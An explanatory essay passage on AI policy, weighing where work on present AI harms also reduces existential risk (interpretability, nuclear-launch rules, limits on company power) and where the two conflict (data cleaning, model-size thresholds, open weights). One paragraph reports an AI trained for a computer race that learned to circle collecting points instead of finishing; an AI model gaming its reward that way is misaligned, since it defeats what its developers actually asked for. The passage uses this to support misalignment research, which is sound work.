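Some spending can address both present harms and the risk of catastrophe. Brauner and Chan suggest in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Research on how to inspect AI models is an example. Byrnes thinks that harmful social media recommendations and out-of-control AI are both harder to prevent because large models are so difficult to interpret. A method for finding out why a model promotes harmful videos might also help researchers tell whether a more powerful model is pursuing a dangerous goal.

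Research on misalignment can also serve both aims. Brookings describes a system that developers trained to collect points in a computer race, which learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing. The same kind of mistake could be disastrous in a much more capable system, so studying it now may provide clues for later.

Rules that keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions are another shared measure. Noema warns that AI built into an autonomous nuclear strike system could behave unexpectedly, and that this is more likely with a flawed system than with a superintelligent one. Such rules would be sensible whichever kind of system someone fears. Limits on the power of AI companies might also serve both aims. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argues that the greatest risks from technology have come from the people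 who control it.

In the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts chose the three areas of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Of these experts, 26.8 percent included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5 percent included the centralisation of power, and 22.1 percent included disinformation. All three can do damage now and could do much more later, so the experts did not divide neatly into those worried about the present and those worried about the future.

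But reducing present harms and reducing existential risk sometimes conflict. Removing biased and abusive text from a model's training data may reduce the harm the model does today, but Swoboda and colleagues note that this could be ineffective against existential risk on some accounts of where that risk comes from. A laboratory with a fixed number of engineers would then have to choose between cleaning the data and studying the model's goals.

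Laws can involve a similar choice. Newsom said he vetoed the California bill partly because it focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as disruptive. Covering only the largest models makes sense if the worry is superhuman AI, but it does nothing about a small program that makes fake pornography. Publishing a model's weights creates another conflict. It lets outsiders look for bias and depend less on a few companies, but it can't be undone.

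### Low priority and no priority

People who put present harms first often don't want to neglect existential risk. Brookings recommends giving most time and energy to urgent problems, but wants research on misalignment to continue. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords considered fears about human existence exaggerated and didn't want them to distract policymakers, but thought catastrophic risks could not be ruled out and noted the lack of early-warning indicators.

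The Brookings article also repeats a comparison attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that worrying about existential risk from AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Hardly anyone thinks we should pay researchers to prevent overcrowding on Mars, so the comparison supports giving the risk no priority, but the article recommends giving it low priority.

The difference between low priority and no priority matters because a ranking can go out of date. In July 2025, a Brookings article said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced a system that, by the company's own measurements, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still directing the work. This undermines one of the article's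 reasons for thinking there was plenty of time, though it doesn't show that superintelligence is near. A government that gives existential risk a low priority can pay a few people to follow such changes and can reconsider its budget in response, while a government that gives the risk no priority has no staff assigned to notice them.
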